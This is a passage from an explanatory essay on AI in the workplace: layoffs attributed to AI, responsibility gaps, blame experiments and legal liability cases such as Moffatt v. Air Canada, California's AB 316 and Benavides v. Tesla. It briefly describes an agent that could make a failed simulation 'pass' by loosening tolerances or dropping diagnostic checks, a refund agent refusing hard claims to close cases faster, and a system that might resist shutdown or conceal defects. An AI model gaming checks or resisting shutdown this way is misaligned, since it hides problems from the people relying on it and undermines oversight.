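A company can cite AI as the reason for staff cuts without being wrong about what AI can do. Futurum Group's *AI Isn't Coming For Your Job Yet and Maybe Never Will* (2026) argues that naming AI as the cause is more often than not "a flattering gloss on ordinary cost-cutting". It points out that American layoffs remain close to normal, whereas they should be rising in the most exposed sectors if machines were displacing workers. On this view, employers' stated reasons deserve much less weight than payroll data.

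According to EMARKETER, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI more than any other reason for American job cuts in June 2026, for the fourth month running, and for 23% of all cuts announced so far that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that some companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that some of the replacement is real. OpenAI sells the technology and would rather not be blamed for unemployment, but Futurum Group's payroll data lend his account some support.

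The label also covers job cuts in which AI replaces nobody. TechTarget (2026) reports that over 97,000 of the more than 127,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026 had been attributed to AI, including cuts made to pay for investment in AI. Angelo notes that Microsoft and Meta have both said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. A company that cuts jobs to fund AI investment may have an accurate idea of what its AI can do.

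Pressure from investors and boards can have the same effect. Gartner's *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing* says that many executives have a board-level mandate to cut costs and see AI as a painless way to do it. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh analysed five years of AI investments and layoff announcements at American public companies. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, explains that managers who have spent heavily on AI face pressure to show a return, and that cutting jobs is a quick way to do it. Some companies began layoffs before they had invested in AI.

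If those managers hoped to impress investors, most failed. The average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, though some companies did much better. Shares in the payments company Block jumped when it eliminated nearly half its workforce in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the cuts as a bet on where the technology was going, but also admitted that he had hired too many people during the pandemic. Dorsey may be wrong about the future, but that would be a different error from overestimating a system Block was already using.

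Fear of rivals can lead a company to act before it has formed a settled belief about AI. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Ivanova, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. The question was about investment, though, and a company that buys AI for fear of its competitors may still wait for results before it dismisses anyone.

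### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct way to test whether a mistaken belief caused a decision is to ask whether the people in charge would have decided differently had they known the truth. At the retailer, someone could show the executive the 400 corrections. If the executive then decided to keep the reviewers, the mistaken belief was the reason for removing them. If the executive still wanted to remove them, the reason was cost or something else, and the 98% figure only made the decision easier to defend.

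No one has tested across many companies whether managers would staff differently if they had better information about AI, but reversals come close to such a test because they show what managers did once they had that information. The Commonwealth Bank restored all 45 jobs, as one would expect if it had sincerely misjudged its chatbot, but the tribunal complaint and bad publicity it faced might have been enough to make it do so. Klarna continued to refuse to replace most people who left, even after Siemiatkowski admitted that quality had dropped, which fits his explanation that the company had given too much weight to cost. Ford's executives admitted to a mistaken belief, but it is uncertain whether any engineer lost a job because of it.

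A company that cuts jobs before it has an AI system in use cannot have misread that system's results. Most of the cuts and freezes in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey appear to be of this kind, so they are evidence of optimism about the future, or of a wish to save money, more than of overestimating a particular deployment. The 55% of HR leaders who found that AI needed more oversight than expected are better evidence of overestimation. Gartner's equal rates of cutting are evidence against the idea that companies respond carefully to results, but they fit cost-cutting and mistaken belief equally well.

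The two causes can also work together. An executive who needs to save money has little reason to ask whether the 98% includes the reviewers' corrections, and may come to sincerely believe that it doesn't. That mistaken belief can then be part of the reason for a cut, even when the wish for savings came first. One way to prevent the mistake is to have the unaided figure measured by someone whose budget does not depend on the result.

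When mistaken belief in an agent's autonomy doesn't explain its wide permissions, convenience is a more likely reason than saving money, because wide access seldom saves a visible sum. Letting an agent use an engineer's existing access takes less time than working out exactly what the agent needs, and a hurried team might do it while knowing that it was unwise. The *Financial Times* also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A target like that encourages people to use agents but gives no guidance on when it is safe to do so.

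### Cuts that held

Journalists are more likely to report job cuts that are reversed than cuts that go as planned. The Commonwealth Bank's 45 job cuts made the news because the bank had to apologise for them. At least one much larger cut has not become a well-known reversal. Salesforce, which sells business software, cut its customer service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after giving some conversations to AI agents, CFO Dive reported in December 2025. Salesforce also sells such agents, so it had a good reason to publicise the number, and a lower headcount does not show whether customers got equally good answers.

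Companies may also cut fewer jobs than the headlines imply. HRD's *Just 17% of employers reducing headcount amid AI gains* reports an EY survey in which 38% of employers benefiting from AI said they were putting the gains into training existing staff. In customer service, where chatbots are most common, a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 leaders found that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs up to early 2027, while 85% were giving their human agents more responsibilities. At the refund desk, that might mean reviewers stop approving simple cases and spend their time on claims that are harder to verify, such as a kettle that a customer says arrived cracked.

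The bias can also run the other way, because companies announce cuts that please investors and say much less when they refill the posts. Hoque and colleagues cite a prediction from the research firm Forrester that employers will reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, but that some of the new jobs will be overseas or lower paid. Someone counting jobs only in the original country would mistake the posts moved overseas for permanent cuts. To measure how often AI replaced the workers it was meant to replace, a researcher would have to select companies when they make cuts and follow all of them for a few years, including those that never appear in the news.

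## Responsibility and blame when an AI system acts

If the retailer removes the reviewers from its refund desk, its refund decisions will no longer have a person's name on them. Suppose the agent then refuses a refund it should have paid, and the customer asks who is to blame. The retailer might sincerely answer that nobody is, because no person made the decision. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine causes harm and, the argument goes, it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

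### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Owners know roughly what a candle will do and accept the consequences when they light it, but they have no control over an explosion and never agreed to risk one.

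He argued that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. Nobody has that control over a learning machine. Its makers do not write the rules it ends up following, and they cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
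3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when a learning machine causes harm in this way, nobody is responsible.

One of Andreas Matthias's examples is an office lift whose software learns from traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she or he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its own settings since it went into service, so nobody at the company could have predicted this. Better design would not remove such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error.

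Matthias assumed that machines cannot be responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that a machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it.

People accept that many accidents are nobody's fault. A responsibility gap is more troubling because the harm looks like something a person did. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) adopts a definition on which a gap exists only if we would have held a person responsible for doing what the machine did.

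The developer's managers knew about the fault behind the forty wrong refusals at the refund desk and released the update anyway, so those refusals do not leave a responsibility gap. A better candidate is a case in which a customer returns a coat because the zip broke on the first day, and mentions that a tailor has looked at it. The agent treats the coat as altered, which the returns policy excludes, and refuses the refund. Suppose the developer had tested the agent honestly, the retailer had chosen it with care, and nobody had seen it make this mistake before. If a clerk rather than the agent had read the message and refused the refund, the clerk would deserve some blame for careless reading.

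The refund agent's model finished training before the retailer bought it, so the agent is more stable than the lift. Until the next update, the developer and the retailer can test the same system that customers will use, but they cannot list in advance every message it will misread.

### The decision to deploy

One objection is that people can control a machine without controlling each thing it does. Nobody at the retailer controlled how the agent interpreted the message about the tailor, but the retailer chose to use the agent and decided what it could do alone and whether a person would look at its refusals. List argues that unpredictability alone does not absolve the people behind a system. They can be responsible because they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it.

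Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but he thought this was a separate question from who is responsible for what the lift did. He also thought that society often has no real choice but to use learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work. He did not think it made sense to require a human expert to check every result, because anyone with enough experts for that would not need the machine.

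That may be true of another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, but it is not true of the refund desk, where reviewers already do the work. An executive who removes them is choosing to allow 400 wrong refunds a month that they were preventing.

The objection is weaker when deploying the agent was a good decision. Suppose the retailer's staff used to make 700 mistakes a month, the agent makes 600 on its own, and the retailer cannot afford both the staff and the agent. Switching to the agent leaves customers better off overall, and it is hard to say what the retailer did wrong when a customer complains about one of the 600 mistakes. The retailer still owes that customer the money and an explanation. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such a case, but the retailer is still accountable and liable, which may be all the customer wants. *Moral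 Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

### Errors that come at a known rate

Matthias's argument also assumes that nobody can foresee what the machine will do. Anyone who counted the reviewers' corrections could have predicted that the agent would get about 600 of next month's 10,000 decisions wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that it would misunderstand the message about the tailor.

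Matthias rejected this reply in a footnote. He argued that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that a rate does not identify which customer will suffer. But people often hold companies responsible for harms that the companies could predict only as a rate. For example, people would blame a jam maker that sold its jam knowing that one jar in a thousand contained broken glass, even if it did not know which jars.

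People can often predict the kind of error a system will make too, and sometimes choose it. The designers of the lung cancer system made it favour false alarms over missed cancers, because missing a cancer is worse. Letting the refund agent pay refunds but not refuse them would be a similar choice.

An organisation that overestimates its agent will also predict the wrong rate, as the executive does by trusting the dashboard's 98%. How good an excuse this is depends on how easily the executive could have found out, and here one question to the reviewers would have been enough. The excuse would be better if the developer had secretly paid contractors to correct the agent's proposals, because then the retailer's own records would have supported the wrong figure.

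### Could the agent itself be responsible?

List questions the premise that machines cannot be responsible, because people already hold some non-human entities responsible. He mainly compares machines with companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy throughout, but the legal proceedings held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed that gap.

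List thinks an AI system could in principle be responsible in the same way if it met three conditions. It would have to be able to judge whether its choices were right or wrong and act on those judgements, have access to the information those judgements require, and have control over which option it took. In 2021 he thought existing systems did not yet qualify.

The refund agent can use only the records that the retailer connects it to, and it has only as much control as the payment system allows. It is harder to say whether it can make moral judgements. List's test is whether people can challenge an entity with reasons and get reasons back. Today's language models can write a fluent defence of a returns policy, and may reverse a refusal when a customer objects. They come closer to passing the test than the systems of 2021 did, but the reasons a model gives may not explain what it did. For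 example, Replit's agent said that it had "panicked", which may not be why it acted as it did.

Unlike a company, the refund agent also has no money to lose. List suggests that responsible AI systems might need assets or insurance. In high-stakes settings, he would have regulators permit an autonomous system only if it is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it.

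*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can fill a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. If so, calling the retailer's agent responsible adds little once the retailer has agreed to answer for it.

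List wants to prevent companies from handing risky decisions to AI systems and then escaping the consequences by claiming that "the algorithm did it". Matthias has also come to emphasise companies. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Many hands

Often several people each contribute a little to a harm, which makes it hard to decide whom to blame. Thompson (1980) described this problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes the same difficulty in organisations.

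The forty wrong refusals are an example of the problem of many hands, because the developer's engineers and managers, the designer of the retailer's summary screen, and the reviewers all contributed to them.

Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility in such cases. One is to blame the person at the top, which at the retailer would mean the director of customer service, who only trusted a supplier. The other is to blame everyone collectively, including warehouse staff who had nothing to do with the refusals. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so willingly, and he sorted officials' excuses in the same way. A reviewer who says "I didn't know the date was wrong" has a good excuse, but the developer's managers do not. The person who designed the summary screen might truthfully say that the agent caused the mistake, but the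 design made it harder to catch.

In a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame because everyone took reasonable care. The problem of many hands is different because several people may have been careless, and the organisation has to find out who. If the retailer blamed only the agent, the forty refusals would look like a responsibility gap even if people had been careless.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to classify her as something to avoid. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whose job was to monitor the car, did not see Herzberg crossing.

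Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, and prosecutors cleared the company of criminal wrongdoing. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The person nearest to a failure can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish and a colleague developed the idea from the history of aviation autopilots in the United States, in which pilots remained responsible for the flight as automated systems took over more of the flying. Elish found the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island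 nuclear plant in 1979. Official and popular accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the operators had no way to learn of some failures elsewhere in the plant from the control room.

Vasquez is a less clear case. There is evidence that she was looking at her phone just before the crash, although she said she was monitoring the car's display. If she was on her phone, she deserved some of the blame. But federal investigators also found shortcomings in Uber's software and organisation, and the people responsible for those were not charged. A person can be partly at fault and still be a moral crumple zone if they take blame that others should share.

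### Credit for the agent, blame for the reviewers

A company may believe both that its system is autonomous and that a person is supervising it. After an accident, managers who believe the system acted by itself may not feel that they did anything wrong, and they expect the supervisor to have stopped it. But a supervisor usually has less control over a system that does more without direction.

Overestimating the agent makes this worse at the refund desk. An executive who mistakes the 98% for the agent's own score credits the agent with the reviewers' 400 corrections. But each of the 200 wrong refunds that reached customers has a reviewer's name on it, so investigating a complaint will lead to a reviewer. The executive could wrongly conclude that the agent is excellent and the reviewers are careless.

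A company can accurately describe the mistake of the person closest to an incident, as Amazon did with an engineer's permissions after the Kiro outage, and still leave out the people who set up the arrangement.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Three groups of researchers published experiments in 2026 on how people assign blame when AI is involved. All of them recruited paid participants online and asked about imaginary cases, so the results may not match how people react to a real loss.

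*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on questions such as how much each was to blame. In the second study, the average blame scores were 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI's score fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the scores were nearly unchanged from the basic story, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

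The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. The person scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same thing. People therefore blamed an AI that chose its own method more than they blamed its user, but less than they blamed a person in its place.

Participants judged the user less harshly when the scenario included more possible causes of the harm. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to run security tests, participants saw the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the work and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame score dropped from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

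A month later, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay, but were not told which member was at fault. Some participants read about an employee working with an AI system, and others read about two employees. They divided responsibility between the two members on a scale of 0 to 100.

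The employee received between 7 and 14 more points when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. This happened even when participants imagined being the employee, and for both serious mistakes and filing errors. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. They argue that people think the AI has less freedom to act, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference, so more than half of the effect has some other cause. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely, but they got the same result four times.

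The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado mainly compared an AI with its user, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person working with an AI to a person working with a colleague. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, they too found that people judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same act.

The studies conflict over who gets the larger share. In Carro and Lagnado's study, an AI that chose its own method got more blame than its user, but in three of the four bank studies the employee got more than half of the responsibility. The stories probably explain much of this, since the first AI clearly chose to rob people and nobody knew what the AI in the bank studies had done. The scales may also matter. Participants in the bank studies had to divide responsibility between the AI and the employee,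 whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants could give both the AI and the user a high score.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let participants blame the organisation that deployed the AI, which neither of the other groups did. In November, they asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories about accidental harm. In one of the four, an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

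Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of them. When they could no longer blame the AI, they moved its share in different ways. Three jurors happened to give the same first answer about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
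| One juror moved the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One juror raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One juror blamed the victim and the user more, and the company less | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

How often blame leaked away from the company depends on where one thinks the AI's share should go. If the company should take all of it, a view that Nguyen and colleagues do not necessarily hold, some leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone's share need only grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This excludes two answers that had given the AI all of the fault, because the proportional method does not work for them.

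Some jurors' explanations show how believing that an AI is autonomous can lead people to excuse a company. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". The same juror put no separate blame on the company, saying it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror also gave the AI some fault, but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

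Jurors who thought that AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame them. Nyilasy and colleagues also found that beliefs about the AI's mind did not explain their results. People seem to care more about how free a system is to act than about whether it has a mind.

Nguyen and colleagues' jurors assigned the AI any fault in only a quarter of their answers, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed it heavily even when they could also blame its developer. Nguyen and colleagues had taught their jurors simplified legal tests for fault and used stories about accidents rather than theft. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

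None of the experiments tested a reviewer who approves an agent's proposals. The bank studies come closest and suggest that people would blame a refund reviewer more for missing an agent's mistake than for missing a junior clerk's. The jurors' answers suggest that the customer with the broken zip might also get some of the blame for mentioning the tailor.

### Accountability before the system acts

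Blame after a harm can at most discourage the next one. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that this is a particular problem for AI agents, and points out that accountability influences people before they act. A clerk tempted to refuse a difficult claim to shorten the queue knows that a manager may ask about it later. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Its developer can correct it afterwards, but the correction does not act as a deterrent. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the agent.

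DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening an error tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the problem the scientists need to see. If the retailer rewarded its refund agent for closing cases quickly, the agent might refuse the claims that take longest to check.

One could argue that the people who make and use an AI agent should be accountable for it, as they are for an autopilot. DeBardeleben partly agrees. The firm should answer for its agent, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to be careful. But that threat can affect what the agent does only through the way the firm has set it up, so DeBardeleben argues that accountability "has to be translated into the deployment before the action occurs". An agent that can only read records needs little of this, but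 one that can change things needs controls that prevent harmful actions and has to leave evidence that someone can review later.

The contrast with human staff is less sharp than this may suggest. DeBardeleben admits that accountability often puts only weak pressure on people, and a careful employer also limits what a new clerk can pay out without approval. But if an employer forgets to set a limit, the clerk may still hold back for fear of the consequences, whereas an AI agent has no such fear. DeBardeleben does not recommend giving agents this fear, because a system with something to lose might resist being switched off or conceal its defects.

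By this argument, before the reviewers leave, the retailer's executive would have to name the person who will answer for wrong refusals and give that person the power to reverse a refusal or stop the agent. The retailer should also show that person the 94% figure. A manager who has accepted in writing that the agent will get about 600 decisions wrong each month cannot later say that the errors were unforeseeable.

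## Legal liability for what an autonomous system does

A court can make a company pay for harm even when nobody there is to blame. If a customer sued over a refund the agent wrongly refused, the retailer might argue that the agent made the decision on its own. Hardly any defendant has tried this argument, and the best-known attempt failed.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On the day his grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline later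 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but did not refund the difference.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's description of the airline's position, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. He rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

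Showing that the chatbot was like an employee would not have helped the airline, since a company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. The airline needed to show that the chatbot was more like an unrelated third party.

Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which required proof of five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
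3. It was negligent in saying so.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada's defence was weak. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore never had to consider a company that could show it had carefully tested a chatbot that still went wrong.

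### California's ban on the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, in defence of a civil claim, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which would include the refund agent and most modern spam filters, but probably not a payroll script that follows fixed steps. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the ban applies along the whole supply chain, from the company that trained the underlying model to the business that uses the finished product.

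A defendant can still dispute causation, for example by showing that the customer returned the coat too late and would have got no refund anyway. It can also argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault, as the retailer could if the developer had hidden a known defect.

Opponents in the technology industry thought the bill premature and bad for innovation. The trade group TechNet also argued that it risked imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged and removed only "a theoretical defense". The committee also asked what recourse an injured person would have if a defendant could blame the tool.

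By June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower and better objection to AB 316. They accepted its aim but feared that a court might read it as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence about causation or other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that defendants could still present such evidence. The bill did not yet state this, but the legislature later added wording that protects those arguments. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, Senate amendments removed the opposition.

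The law may change the outcome of few cases, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument it bans. The Children's Advocacy Institute argued for acting early because an AI system has no bank account or insurance, so if a company successfully blamed one, nobody would compensate the injured person. It also expected well-funded companies to spend years litigating the question if the legislature left it open.

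The institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. The comparison suggests stricter liability than the law provides, because in California a dog's owner generally has to pay for a bite even if they were careful, while a careful company can still win a negligence case about its AI.

The line between the banned argument and permitted ones is also unclear. Before the amendments, the Assembly committee quoted its sister committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. The final law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. In the case of the coat with the broken zip, the retailer could not argue that the agent refused the refund by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent mistaking a tailor's inspection for an alteration. Courts will have to decide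 how different those two arguments are.

### What an injured person must prove

The table compares four ways to claim against a company for what its AI system did. The details vary from country to country.

| Kind of claim | What the injured person must prove | Main difficulty with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company owed them something under their agreement and did not provide it | Only helps people who have a contract with the company |
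| Negligence | The company owed them a duty of care and caused a foreseeable harm by taking too little care | Showing what the company should have done differently |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | Usually covers injury and damaged property, but not lost money alone |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | The AI did something that would have been wrongful if an employee had done it as part of the job | No settled standard of how careful an AI system must be |

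Negligence law turns on what counts as reasonable care. American courts often use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that AI makes B hard to define. Suppose a hospital uses a system to find tumours that doctors cannot see. A doctor cannot check its findings by looking, so the burden of checking is practically infinite, and the hospital may escape liability because no affordable precaution existed. But the hospital could take other precautions, such as ordering a biopsy before treatment or not using the system for cases that nobody can confirm.

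Nanda Min Htin, an AI governance lawyer, warns that when even a system's developers cannot explain a failure, courts may infer carelessness from the accident itself. Htin proposes that in such cases courts explicitly presume the developer was negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. This would help injured people, who rarely have access to the developer's records. However, a developer could fully follow a standard and still sell a system that makes too many mistakes.

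Some legal scholars favour strict liability for AI. Htin objects that it would burden innovation, could discourage developers from publishing models for others to build on, and suits products that stay the same after sale better than systems that keep changing. However, strict liability would spare injured people from having to identify the precaution the company should have taken, which is the hardest part of the case.

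The analogy with employees comes from a long-standing rule that an employer must pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Under the same rule for AI, the retailer would have to pay whenever its agent did something that would have been careless in a clerk. The customer would not need to show a fault in the managers' decisions or in the software.

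The analogy could also help companies. An employer is not normally liable for harm an employee causes on what English judges call "a frolic of his own", such as when a delivery driver takes the van on a private trip and hits someone. A company could claim that its agent was on a frolic when it did something nobody asked for, which would revive the argument that the AI acted on its own. California's statute would probably block that argument. Elsewhere, a court that adopted the analogy would have to decide whether software can have purposes of its own, unless it treated everything an agent does with the access its deployer gave it as part of the job.

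### The EU's new product rules

The European Union is replacing its 1985 product liability rules. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

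Proving a defect inside a large AI model can be very difficult. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. Htin emphasises that the developer must then produce evidence, such as its logs, to rebut the presumption.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, not purely financial losses. Neither the executive who missed a meeting nor a customer wrongly refused a refund could claim under it.

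In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. A person who loses money because of an AI system in the EU must therefore rely mainly on national law, which differs between countries.

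### A driver, a car and a jury

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault between a driver and the company whose technology he trusted. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

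Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to expect too much of it. McGee admitted fault but testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

In August 2025 the jury found that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

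The verdict against Tesla contrasts with the Tempe case, in which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver's serious mistake did not excuse Tesla, because the jury could also consider whether the company had made such a mistake more likely. The case is weaker evidence about systems that act alone, because Autopilot still required the driver to supervise it.

The effect of percentages like these depends on the liability rule, as Nguyen and colleagues explain in the legal background to their study of mock jurors. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect all of the compensation from any defendant partly at fault, which matters if the others cannot pay. If that rule had applied to the whole loss in *Benavides*, Tesla could have had to pay the full $129 million in compensation.

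Most American states reduce an injured person's compensation in proportion to their share of the fault, and many bar it entirely if that share is above about half. A few states still use contributory negligence, under which a person who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. In those states, a juror who shifts a little blame from an AI system to the injured person could leave that person with no compensation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users jointly and severally liable when they use generative AI without reasonable care, to reduce the harm from misplaced blame.

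### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

Under a Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), courts must divide fault between the developer and deployer of automated technology according to how much each contributed. The rule applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws when the technology materially influenced a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

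A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A bank that used a marketing tool to decide who could have a loan would itself be responsible for that choice. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer with more bargaining power cannot shift all its losses to its customers. Using automated technology is not a defence to liability under other laws.

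Colorado's law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the legislature dropped the earlier act's duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, its annual impact assessments, and its defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and fixed the violations they found. Texas still protects developers who follow such a framework.

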